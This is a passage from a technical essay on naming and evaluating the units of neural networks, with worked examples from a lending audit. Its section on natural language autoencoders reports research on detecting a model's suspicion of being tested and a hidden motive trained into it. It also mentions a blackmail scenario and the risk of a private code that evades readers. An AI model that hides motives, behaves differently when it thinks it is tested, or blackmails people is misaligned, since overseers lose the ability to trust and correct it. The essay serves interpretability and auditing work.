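3. enlarges each grid to the size of its picture and marks the area above the threshold,
4. computes the IoU of the marked areas and each concept's annotated areas, over all the pictures, and
5. names the channel after the concept with the highest IoU, as long as it exceeds 0.04.

An IoU cutoff of 0.04 is low. If the marked areas and the concept's areas are equally large in total, it requires only about 8% of one to overlap the other. But using a fixed threshold for marking pixels makes high scores impossible for common concepts. If sky fills 10% of the total picture area, a channel that marks only 0.5% of the area can't score more than 0.05 for sky, even if every pixel it marks is sky. A low IoU may therefore be due more to the threshold than to the channel.

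Annotation takes the most work, and the main limit is the list of 1,200 concepts. A channel that responds to anything else gets the nearest available name or none. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, extended the list by combining its concepts with AND, OR and NOT. Their search starts with the best single concepts, tries adding another concept to each, keeps the few best formulas and repeats, up to ten concepts. It labeled one neuron "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Increasing the maximum formula length from one concept to ten raised the average IoU from 0.059 to 0.099.

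The same search works on a lending model, where the form's fields can serve as the list. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 applicants had a recent fall in income, and 260 of these activate the unit. The IoU for "income fell" is 260 ÷ (500 + 288 − 260) = 0.49, higher than the 0.30 for "parental leave". Suppose also that 300 applicants had a fall in income and kept the same employer, and that 250 of these activate the unit. The IoU for "income fell AND same employer" is 250 ÷ (300 + 288 − 250) = 0.74. This name would also suggest to the auditor why the unit activates for nearly everyone on leave and for many other people.

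Allowing longer formulas never worsens the fit to the probe set, because the search can keep a shorter formula if no longer one fits better. Some of the improvement is therefore luck, and a formula of ten concepts joined by OR may be little more than a list of the pictures that happened to activate the neuron.

CLIP-Dissect, which Oikarinen and Weng published in 2023, needs no annotations. It relies on CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures so that a picture and a fitting caption produce similar lists of numbers. The method uses CLIP to score how well every word on a list fits every picture in the probe set. It then names the neuron with the word whose scores best match the neuron's activations on the same pictures. Oikarinen and Weng named all the neurons in five layers of ResNet-50, a standard image network, in four minutes. Users can change the word list without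 annotating anything. But the names depend on CLIP, so the method can't distinguish things that CLIP can't.

Another way to get a bigger vocabulary is to arrange it as a hierarchy. Dalal and colleagues (2024) did so with Concept Induction, a technique from symbolic AI, using about two million classes derived from Wikipedia. For each neuron they formed a positive set of pictures that activate it strongly and a negative set that activate it weakly or not at all. The pictures already had annotations of the objects in them, which the team linked to classes in the hierarchy. The program then searches for a class, or a combination of classes, that includes as many positives and excludes as many negatives as possible:

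coverage = (positives included + negatives excluded) ÷ (all positives and negatives)

Because the classes form a hierarchy, the answer can be more general than any of the annotations. If the positives contain sofas, desks and wardrobes, the program can return "furniture" even if no annotator wrote that word. The method still can't name a property that isn't an annotated object, such as blur or camera angle. Coverage also leaves out pictures that activate the neuron moderately.

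### Writing a sentence

Free text removes the list. For images, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues built MILAN (2022), a captioning model that they trained on people's descriptions of the picture regions that most activate particular neurons. Given a new neuron's top regions, MILAN looks for the description *d* that maximises

log P(*d* | regions) − λ log P(*d*)

The first term favours descriptions that fit the regions. The second, with a weight λ, penalises descriptions that would fit almost anything, so "dogs' noses" can score higher than "objects" even if both are true. The team also used MILAN to audit networks trained on pictures with blurred faces. Its descriptions led them to neurons that respond to faces anyway, and nobody had to annotate the faces first.

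For text, the usual method comes from *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI. They had GPT-4 write a description for each of the 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much older and smaller model. One of their examples is a neuron whose strongest passages are about the Marvel superhero films. Its route to a name goes as follows:

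1. GPT-2 XL processes a large collection of short passages, and the program records the neuron's activation on every token.
2. The program picks the passages with the highest activations. They include a piece of film journalism about the director Joss Whedon reuniting the Avengers.
3. It rescales the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10 and lists each token beside its number.
4. GPT-4 receives these lists, along with worked examples for other neurons and an instruction to summarise in one sentence what the neuron is looking for.
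5. GPT-4 answers: "references to movies, characters, and entertainment".

A person who looked at the same kind of passages might well have said "Marvel". GPT-4's answer is true of all the passages, but it also implies that the neuron would be active on a review of a romantic comedy, and the passages give no reason to expect that. The instruction to GPT-4 also includes the assumption that each neuron looks for some particular thing. GPT-4 will write a sentence whether or not the neuron has a single pattern, so a fluent sentence is no evidence that it does.

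Bills and colleagues tested each description by having GPT-4 predict activations from it and comparing the predictions with the real activations. They warned, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) repeats, that a description can pass this test by capturing something merely correlated with what the unit responds to, and then fail when the data change. "Marvel" could be such a correlate if every passage about Marvel in the probe set is also film journalism.

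SAEs can have millions of features, which made the cost of naming and scoring them more pressing. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues therefore built an open-source pipeline, described in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). It works much like the one above but uses simpler input. The explaining model, which can be an open one such as Llama, receives about 40 short excerpts per feature, with markers around the activating tokens. EleutherAI, the non-profit research group behind the pipeline, estimated in 2024 that naming and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for the earlier approach. Most of the saving comes from cheaper scoring. At the lower price, an auditor can afford a first name for every feature, but not a careful human check of each.

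All these methods describe what activates a unit. Other methods name a unit by its effect on the model's output, which may be quite different.

### How the evidence shapes the name

Two people can run the same naming method on the same unit and get different names if they test the unit on different inputs.

The choice of probe set matters most. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) explained the same image models with different probe sets and got very different explanations. The same problem occurs in text, where annotators described the same direction in BERT differently for each dataset. If a lender's probe set contains only mortgage applications, a unit for "large purchases" may be named "houses", and wording the description more carefully won't fix that.

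The next choice is how many weak activations to include. Researchers usually show only the strongest examples, which tend to look cleaner than the rest. Someone who saw only the top examples for the Arabic-script feature would not know that about one in five activating tokens was not Arabic script. Paulo and colleagues found that sampling from the whole range of activations gives descriptions that cover more of the contexts where a feature is active, but sometimes describe the strongest examples less well.

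People disagree about whether a unit's name should account for its weaker activations. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), Oikarinen and Weng found that the highest activations account for only a very small part of a neuron's effect on an image network, and that the inputs behind weaker activations are often quite different. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026), Ji, Hu and colleagues object that low activations may lead to ambiguous interpretations. Both can be right, but the first point seems more important for an audit. Suppose a unit lowers each applicant's credit score in proportion to its activation. If 10 people activate it at 5.0 and 1,000 people at 0.5, the weak activations lower scores by ten times as much in total (500 against 50). A name based on the 10 would not describe the people who account for most of the harm.

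The choice of concepts in a fixed list also affects the name a unit gets. If the list includes "maternity" but not "sick leave", a unit for any kind of leave is more likely to be called "maternity". Some concepts are also too hard to detect to be very useful explanations. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the concepts in a probe set are often harder for a model to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. If a network can recognise a bedroom more reliably than a pillow, "it is a bedroom because there is a pillow" is a doubtful account of what the network does.

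They also asked how many concepts people can handle. Methods of this kind often use hundreds or thousands, but in their studies with human participants, explanations became much less useful beyond 32 concepts, so they recommend that as an upper limit. The limit applies to the concepts in an explanation, not to the list a method picks from. An auditor can still search two million classes for a unit's name, but an explanation that uses 200 of them would be too long for a loan officer.

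### Names with more than one part

A single word or sentence can't easily express that a unit responds strongly to one thing and weakly to another. Oikarinen and Weng's alternative is a weighted sum:

predicted activation = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃ + …

Here each *p* is the estimated probability that a concept is present in the input, and each *w* is a weight that the method fits to the neuron's activations. The fitting favours sums with few terms. An invented neuron might be described as 3.0 × "dog" + 1.2 × "fur coat" + 0.4 × "carpet". This predicts a strong response to a dog, a slightly stronger one to a dog on a carpet and a modest one to a fur coat. The name "dog" wouldn't convey these differences. But the sum can't express conditions such as "a dog, but only if there's no carpet" unless combined concepts are added to the list. It's also less like a name. If a regulator asks what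 the neuron responds to, reading out the weights is accurate but may not give an answer anyone can use.

It may be better to give a polysemantic neuron several separate names. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models with a team of AI agents. The first agent looks at passages that strongly activate the neuron and lists every plausible pattern. The second breaks these patterns into single conditions, each of which evidence could refute. The third groups conditions with similar meanings. For example, one neuron might have a group for expressions of cause and effect and another for uses of prepositions. Each group then gets its own description, which a fourth agent repeatedly rewrites, using all the earlier attempts and their scores. The scores measure how well each description predicts activations on held-out text. Most of the benefit comes within five rounds.

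The number of meanings per neuron averaged between 4.5 and 5.5 in the tested layers of Llama 3.1 8B, but only between 2.2 and 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Llama's neurons may be more mixed, but the number also depends on the clustering method and on how many conditions the agents write, so it isn't a direct count of a neuron's meanings. The rewriting raised the scores by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer, but required many more calls to a language model for each neuron. This gain was measured against the same system without the rewriting, so it supports the feedback loop but doesn't test the decision to split the neuron.

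Splitting also makes it easier for descriptions to pass, because the system tests each one on the passages in its own group. With fine enough groups, even a neuron that responds to many unrelated things could get a clear name for each group. Someone using the result would want to know whether the names together predict when the neuron is active and when it isn't.

Ji and colleagues test candidate names as part of the naming process. They first discard neurons that don't respond distinctively to anything, which they identify by a low ratio of 99th-percentile activation to median activation. For each remaining neuron, they take the 20 pictures with the highest activations, crop them to the region the neuron responds to, and group similar crops. CLIP then picks two candidate names for each group from a fixed list. An image generator draws new pictures of each candidate, and they measure how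 often these activate the neuron. For one neuron, both "Small Round Beards" and "Curly Dense Coat" had come from high-activation pictures, but generated pictures of the second activated it at a rate of 0.98 and those of the first at only 0.26.

Testing a name on generated images catches names that look right but aren't, which the simpler methods would have kept. On ResNet-50, the surviving names had an average activation rate of 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect, although a method that filters names by activation rate should do well on that measure. The test can't catch names that are too narrow, because the activation rate measures only recall. If a neuron fires on all dogs, images of poodles will activate it nearly every time, and "poodle" will pass. The images also depend on what the generator has learned to draw.

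### Choosing the names before training

An engineer who is still designing a model can choose the names first and train the units to match. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) did this in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, using networks that first predict a set of annotated concepts and then compute the answer from those predictions alone. For knee X-rays, the concepts include bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the answer is a grade for the severity of arthritis. A doctor who sees that the model has missed a bone spur can correct that unit, and the model recomputes the grade.

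When the team trained both parts together, they minimised

error on the answer + λ × (total error on the concepts)

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. This needs annotations for every concept on the training examples, and someone has to know in advance which concepts matter. It also doesn't help an auditor who receives a finished model of the ordinary kind.

Even with the names fixed in advance, a unit can carry information that its name doesn't cover. This is called leakage, and it happens because the unit usually outputs a probability rather than a yes or no. Suppose a lending model has a unit named "income fell". It outputs 0.10 for every applicant whose income didn't fall, 0.90 for those whose income fell for most reasons, and 0.97 for those whose income fell because they went on parental leave. With a threshold of 0.5, the unit has a precision and recall of 1, so the name appears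 to fit perfectly. But the next part of the model receives the actual probabilities. If it multiplies the unit's output by −10, people on leave lose 0.7 points more than other people with the same fall in income. A deeper network after the bottleneck could turn the gap between 0.90 and 0.97 into a much larger difference.

Joint training encourages concept units to carry information beyond their concepts, since that information can reduce the error on the answer. Training the concepts first and then freezing them doesn't fully prevent this. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) trained concept units to recognise only the handwritten digits four and five. They then showed these units other digits, so the correct answer for both concepts was always no. A classifier could still use the units' values to tell odd digits from even ones better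 than chance.

Engineers can block this particular route by passing on only a yes or no from each unit. The model then loses any accuracy that depended on the extra information, which may be a lot if the list of concepts is incomplete. An auditor can look for leakage by checking whether the unit's value predicts leave among applicants with the same annotation, here those whose income fell. In the example, it would predict leave perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. The usual test of the name would not detect this leakage, because it compares applicants whose income fell with those whose income didn't.

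### Turning whole activations into text

The most recent methods generate a text description of all of a layer's activations at one token, instead of naming individual units. Each description applies only to that token in that input, whereas a unit's name has to hold across inputs. Still, these descriptions can suggest properties that nobody had thought to look for.

The simplest tool is the logit lens, which needs no training. It treats a middle layer's activations as if they came from the last layer and converts them into the most likely next tokens (*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). The Jacobian lens chooses tokens by estimating how small changes in a layer's activations affect later computation, averaged over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by grouping similar activations, making a separate estimate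 for each group and mostly discarding the groups that gave poor results. In preliminary results, their version, the J++ lens, picked out the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably. But all of these lenses produce isolated tokens. For an applicant's letter, they might show "baby" and "salary", and the auditor would have to work out how the two are connected.

Other methods train a language model to answer questions about activations. *LatentQA* trained one on a dataset of activations paired with questions and answers, and later versions are called Activation Oracles. An auditor could ask, "Is this applicant on leave?" and get a sentence back. But to train such a model, researchers need activations for which they already know the right answers, usually because the answers are in the text the original model was processing. It is much harder to check whether the trained model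 is also right about things that aren't in the text.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) comes closest to naming a unit. Its explaining models learn to answer questions such as which inputs activate a given direction in a given layer, using descriptions that an outside procedure produced by running the target model on many inputs. This could reduce the work of naming new units, but the explaining models can also learn the procedure's mistakes.

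Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) don't need known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them at Anthropic from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of one of the words in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, sees only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards the verbalizer when the reconstruction is close. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

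FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) ÷ (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A reconstructor that always guessed the mean would get 0, and a perfect one would get 1.

The reward does not require the text to be readable or true, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To get sensible text, the team first trained both copies on another model's summaries of the passage leading up to each activation. That alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and later training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. To check for such a code, the team paraphrased the paragraphs, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only a little, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

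An explanation can have a fairly high FVE and still contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a particular chronicle that the passage never mentioned. The mistake can still help the reconstructor, because the chronicle's title indicates that the subject is Korean history. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and that deleting false claims related to the passage harmed it more than deleting unrelated false claims. The rate of false claims about the input didn't fall as training went on, as *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) also notes. Claims were right more often when they were about the general theme rather than details, and when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens.

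Statements about the input can be checked by reading it, but statements about what the model is computing cannot, so Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) looks for indirect checks. The team sampled 50 tokens from each of many transcripts and counted a transcript if the NLA's text for any of those tokens referred to an evaluation or test. This happened for 26% of problems in a well-known coding benchmark but for less than 1% of ordinary conversations with Anthropic's Claude models. Rewriting test prompts to be more realistic tended to lower the figure, as one would expect if the text reflects something the model represents.

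But the method also misses cases. In a test where a model could blackmail an engineer, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the NLA's text indicated suspicion. This is partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response. But even at tokens right next to the written suspicion, the NLA's text didn't mention it. An auditor therefore can't conclude that a property is absent because an NLA's text doesn't mention it.

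Anthropic also tried NLAs in a full audit. Researchers had trained a model to have a hidden motive, which was to do whatever it had learned reward models (the programs that grade answers during training) mistakenly prefer. An AI agent had to find this motive without access to the training data. It succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA, and in less than 3% with other interpretability tools. The choice of layer also mattered. NLAs trained on a layer just before the middle of the model produced text that mentioned reward models, while the text from those trained two-thirds of the way through mentioned only some of the habits that resulted from the motive.

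NLAs take a lot of compute because they write hundreds of tokens for each activation, and Anthropic considers it impractical to run them on every token of a long transcript. They also work only on target models that can produce language, because the verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model. A bank could use one on a chatbot that discusses loans with customers, but not on a conventional scoring model that turns a form into a number.

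Anthropic's interpretability team nevertheless moved towards methods like these during 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output catches less. By December, Anthropic was running production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, although the team didn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

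## Testing whether the name fits

The search in the lending example chose the name "income fell AND same employer", which has an IoU of 0.74 with the unit's activity. That figure is probably too high, because it was computed on the same 10,000 applications the search used to choose the name. A fair test uses applications the search did not use, and measures how well someone who knows only the name can predict when the unit is active.

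A program can apply the name to a loan form by looking up the two fields. A name such as "references to movies, characters, and entertainment" requires a judge to decide whether it fits each input. With thousands of units to check, the judge is nearly always a language model, and its mistakes also affect the score.

### Four ways to score a name

OpenAI's researchers used simulation scoring for their GPT-2 XL names. The judge reads the name and a passage, and predicts the unit's activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the real activations *a* and the predictions *p*, over all the tokens of all the passages:

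*r* = Σ(*a* − *ā*)(*p* − *p̄*) ÷ √( Σ(*a* − *ā*)² × Σ(*p* − *p̄*)² )

where *ā* and *p̄* are the averages. Suppose the real activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2. A judge that predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0 gets 0.97, even though it missed the weak activation at the end. A judge that puts the 10 on the second token instead gets −0.32. Doubling every prediction changes nothing, so the judge has to get the pattern right but not the scale.

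Simulation takes a lot of compute because it needs a prediction for every token. Detection scoring needs only one answer per passage. The tester mixes passages that activate the unit with passages that don't, and the judge uses the name to tell them apart. The score is the judge's accuracy or AUROC.

Fuzzing again tests tokens, but the judge gives only yes-or-no answers. The tester marks a few tokens in each passage, sometimes the ones that activated the unit and sometimes others, and the judge decides whether the marked tokens fit the name. According to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, fuzzing scores track simulation scores more closely than other scores do. SAE features are inactive on most tokens, so simulating one mostly means finding the few tokens that activate it.

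Running detection and fuzzing together helps because a name can get the tokens right and the context wrong. For example, a unit that fires on "the" only in legal contracts might be named "the word 'the'". A judge given this name will do well at fuzzing, since the correct marks are always on "the", but badly at detection, since almost every English passage contains the word.

The last method works in the opposite direction, with the tester making new inputs that fit the name and checking whether they activate the unit. For each name they tested, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit and put each into a sentence. This tests cases that a random sample of text would rarely include. It can't show what else activates the unit, so they also searched a large body of text for inputs that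 activated it and asked GPT-3.5 whether those fit the name.

### Names that are too broad or too narrow

The pets neuron of Oikarinen and colleagues, which fires on only the two dogs and the cat among six animals, shows why a test has to look in both directions. These are the scores of four possible names:

| Name | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
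| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

(In the paper's own table, the headings "precision" and "recall" are the other way round.)

A name that is too broad lowers recall, because the unit doesn't activate on much of what the name covers. A name that is too narrow lowers precision, as when someone names a polysemantic unit after only one of the things it responds to. If a unit detects pets, precision alone can't rule out the name "animal", and recall alone can't rule out "dog" or "cat".

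Many published tests measure only precision or only recall. In perhaps the most common test, people see the inputs that activate a unit most and judge whether the name fits them. This measures precision, and only at the highest activations, so "animal" would pass. Tests on generated inputs measure recall, so "cat" would pass.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores with two checks that imitate these two faults. The missing-labels check imitates a name that is too narrow, and the extra-labels check, which doubles the number of annotations, imitates one that is too broad. To pass a check, a score had to fall by at least 0.001 on more than 90% of neurons, both for real neurons and for simulated ones that matched their concept perfectly. Only five scores passed both checks, among them correlation, F1 and IoU. On the real neurons, correlation fell for over 99% in both checks, while precision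 fell for 99% in the missing-labels check and for none in the extra-labels check.

Correlation passes only if the tester samples inputs evenly. Researchers often save money by testing on some of the unit's strongest inputs plus a few random ones. With such a sample, correlation fell for only 60% of real neurons in the extra-labels check. A name that is too broad is wrong on inputs that it covers but the unit doesn't respond to, and a few random inputs will rarely include one.

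The same thing happened when the team tested neurons whose correct names they already knew, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier, where each neuron stands for a class. They measured how reliably each score ranked correct names above wrong ones (the maximum is 1). Correlation was highest at 0.88, while F1 and IoU both reached 0.81. Correlation on the less demanding kind of sample reached 0.66.

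### A name accepted on recall alone

Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, named the 64 neurons in one layer of a network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene. They chose the names with Concept Induction, which picks them from a hierarchy of classes. To test each name, they collected up to 100 matching pictures from Google Images, and confirmed the name if at least 80% of the pictures used in the test activated the neuron. They confirmed 32 of the 64 names.

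This criterion measures only recall. The study also measured how often each neuron fired on the pictures for other names, but did not use that figure in the confirmation.

| Confirmed name | Pictures of the named thing that activate the neuron | Other pictures that activate it |
|---|---|---|
| snowy_mountain | 95.0% | 52.6% |
| fence | 98.8% | 77.9% |
| cars | 97.5% | 72.8% |
| crosswalk | 81.3% | 23.4% |

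If one picture in ten showed a snowy mountain, only about one in six of the pictures that activated the "snowy_mountain" neuron would show one. Five other neurons in the layer have the same name, and they fire on between 41% and 68% of pictures without a snowy mountain. Someone who knew only the name could not tell these six neurons apart.

The study also tested, on pictures it had set aside, whether pictures of the named thing activate the neuron more strongly than other pictures do. Of the 32 names, 29 passed, and "cars", "plant" and "field" failed. For the "snowy_mountain" neuron above, the median activation was 5.99 on snowy mountains and 0.23 on everything else. The neuron therefore seems to respond more strongly to snowy mountains, and it might detect them well at a higher threshold. An auditor would have to choose that threshold and measure the precision before relying on the name.

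### High scores for bad names

Huang and colleagues tested the names that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose names had a simulation score of at least 0.8, the top 0.6%. If the scores measured how well a name fits, these names should have been excellent.

The average F1 was 0.56. The neurons fired on 64% of the test items that fit their names, and only 50% of the items that activated them fit the names. (This paper also swaps the words "precision" and "recall".) One neuron, named "days of the week", fired on a sentence about Wednesday and one about Philadelphia, but not on one about Thursday. The names still did much better than names taken from other neurons, which had an F1 of zero.

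The simulation scores came from ten passages per neuron, five that activated it strongly and five random ones. Huang and colleagues show how little such a small sample can reveal. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but is named "the years 2000 and 2001". The name is wrong about half of what it covers, but the score will drop only if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand contains it, the chance is about 0.5%.

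Some names were also too vague to test properly. More than 30% of the GPT-4 names contain the phrase "related to". Another name is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether a question mark should count, so two careful judges could score it differently without either making a mistake.

Huang and colleagues then checked whether the named neurons affect what the model does. If some neurons represent the year in "The year after 2023 is", then giving them the values they have for the year 2000 should make the model answer 2001. The team ran similar tests on numbers, verb tenses and capital cities. On most of the tasks, changing the neurons with the best-scoring names worked about as well as changing random neurons, so the names were a poor guide to which neurons to change. Neurons that the team picked for their correlation with the relevant words did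 far better, but it took hundreds of them, and no single neuron was enough on any task. Part of the problem may therefore be the use of single neurons as the unit, rather than GPT-4's names.

### Cases that the test leaves out

A name can also pass because the test inputs have the same gaps as the inputs that suggested it. The annotators who described directions in BERT gave the same direction different meanings for different datasets. Each description could have passed a test on unseen sentences from its own dataset. Researchers call this an interpretability illusion, and they can catch it by testing the name on data from another source.

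This could be dangerous in medicine. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, imagine a neuron in a chest X-ray model that people believe represents lung opacity but that responds to a particular hospital's markings. If those markings appear on the same X-rays as opacity, no number of X-rays from that hospital will expose the mistake.

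Chanin and colleagues identified a further problem in SAEs, called feature absorption. A feature appears to track a property but has arbitrary exceptions, and a different feature fires on those instead. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an example of this kind from the language model Gemma-2-9B. One feature fires on words that start with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which has its own feature. Both features seem fine when viewed separately, and one of the experts in the study noticed the gap only by comparing them side by side.

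An overall recall figure can hide this. The parental-leave unit in the lending model fires on 90 of the 100 people on leave. If the ten it misses are scattered at random, it is a decent but noisy detector. But if those ten are the only adoptive parents in the group, the unit has a recall of 1 for birth parents and 0 for adoptive parents, and an auditor who watched only this unit would never find out how the model treats adoption. The auditor should list the main kinds of case that the name covers and measure recall for each one. When a feature doesn't fire, the model may still have the information, because another feature may be carrying it.

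Kim and colleagues also compared automatic scores with human judgment. Three experts sorted the 16,384 features of one SAE, and their estimates of the share with good explanations ranged from 45% to 51%. The most common fault was that a feature had no coherent pattern. A procedure that used only fixed score thresholds accepted 58% of these incoherent features as well explained. These figures are rough, because each expert labeled only about 100 features fully by hand and a classifier extended the labels to the rest. One of the researchers, working with a language model, produced the reference labels for the 58% figure. Even so, a procedure that accepts names for units with no pattern will give an auditor false confidence.

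### Does the score depend on the name at all?

One way to test a score is to compute it where there should be nothing to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They had a language model name 100 features from each SAE and scored the names by fuzzing. In the largest model, the trained and random versions scored about the same.

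The names could still be right. Features in the random models tended to fire on one token or a handful, and a name like "the word 'river'" can be true of such a feature. When the team replaced the input to the trained model with fresh noise at every token, so that a word no longer looked the same twice, the scores fell to nearly chance. The score therefore depends on whether a feature has a describable pattern, but it doesn't show that the model learned the pattern in training. In later layers, features became less tied to particular words in the trained models but not in the random ones, and the fuzzing score didn't reflect this difference.

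The result also depends on model size. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smaller models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear gap in a one-layer model.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In their main comparison, names for a partly random SAE had an average detection accuracy of 0.87, against 0.90 for an ordinary one. But this partly random SAE was not very random. Training could move each feature's direction as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. A direction at that limit is 0.8 times the starting direction plus 0.6 times another direction that training can choose freely. Training could also adjust the part of the SAE that determines which inputs activate each feature.

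When the team fixed that second part at random values, so that training could change only the activation thresholds and the output directions, just about 30% of the features had names with an accuracy above 0.7 (guessing would give 0.5). Detection scoring can therefore be used to distinguish a trained SAE from one whose features fire on random patterns, but it is much less useful for checking whether the features are the ones the model uses. The paper presents its results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs and doesn't conclude that SAEs are useless.

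A judge might also get a good score without reading the name. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked at fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website with names and scores for SAE features. In passages that activated the feature, the program that built the tests had marked only the tokens with fairly high activations. In the other passages, it had marked a fixed number of tokens, based on how many tokens were active at all. As a result, passages that should get a "no" had 3.6 marks on average, compared with 1.9 for those that should get a "yes".

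Chen wrote a rule that answers "no" whenever a passage has exactly that fixed number of marks, without using the name or the text. Across 1,001 stored tests of 500 features from GPT-2 small, the rule's balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had served as judges. However, the rule needed the fixed number as an input. A version that used only the marks scored 0.902 on 500 new features, where the judges scored 0.844. On a much smaller set of tests from another model, the comparison was inconclusive.

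The judges do not seem to have been counting marks too. Chen rebuilt the tests so that both kinds of passage had the same pattern of marks. The counting rule fell to 0.499, which is chance, while the score of the one original judge that Chen could rerun changed by only 0.001. So that judge was probably using the name all along. But the 0.838 lacks a baseline, so nobody looking at that number alone could have known whether it came from the name or from the marks.

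Simulation scores have a similar weakness. In a sample of 400 of OpenAI's neurons, GPT-4's simulations had an average correlation of 0.160 with the real activations. Predicting each passage's true average activation for every token in it would have scored 0.288. Much of a simulation's score can therefore come from predicting which passages activate the neuron, without identifying which words in them matter.

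Chen also ran a cleaner test on 49 features, using 64-token passages cut from ordinary web text at random points so that the judge could not use a token's position as a clue. The judge was Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers instead of writing text. Its simulated activations had a correlation of 0.331 with the real ones when it was given the right name, and 0.013 when it was given another feature's name. Most of the 0.331 came from picking out the right tokens within a passage. An open model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 with the right names and 0.019 with shuffled ones. These scores depend on the name, although a correlation of 0.331 is far from what a full description of a feature would give.

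None of this shows that published rankings of features or SAEs are wrong. Jev ranked the 49 features in much the same order on the stored passages as on the clean ones, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Chen's pre-planned test for distorted rankings showed no harm, but the test may not be sensitive. When Chen deliberately planted a misleading cue in about half the features, the test missed it in all 200 attempts.

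### How much a score moves by chance

An auditor usually cares about one particular unit, and so needs to know whether that unit would get the same score again. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested this by repeatedly scoring about 250 features per experiment, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They report the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. A share of 1 would mean that each feature always gets the same score, and they count anything below 0.5 as poor. In each cell, the first figure is for Pythia-160M and the second is for Apertus-8B, a larger language model.

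| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The random sample of activating passages | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| The collection of text | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| The model that wrote the names | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| The wording of the name | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Rewording a name hardly affects simulation and detection, as it should. Fuzzing is unreliable throughout. The top row shows the most serious problem. The choice of random sample should make no difference, but the ten features with the best simulation or detection scores on one sample overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as two random sets of ten would.

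This did not show in the averages. On Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text, while individual features moved up and down. A low share can also mean that the features are all about equally easy to name, in which case a little noise will reshuffle them. But that wouldn't help an auditor who had chosen a unit because it came top, since a score from a single sample is weak evidence about any one unit.

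Yan and colleagues worked out how large a sample has to be. Naming a unit resembles training a model in reverse: training looks for a network that matches a human concept, and naming looks for a concept that matches part of a network. The theory of how well a model's training results carry over to new data therefore applies to names too. Suppose someone picks a name from a list of *N* candidates. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured score of every name on the list is within this margin of its true value:

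margin = √( ln(2*N* ÷ δ) ÷ 2*m* )

Here *m* is the number of inputs that count towards the score. For accuracy, that is all inputs; for precision, only those that activate the unit; for recall, only those that the name covers; and for IoU, those that activate the unit, are covered by the name, or both.

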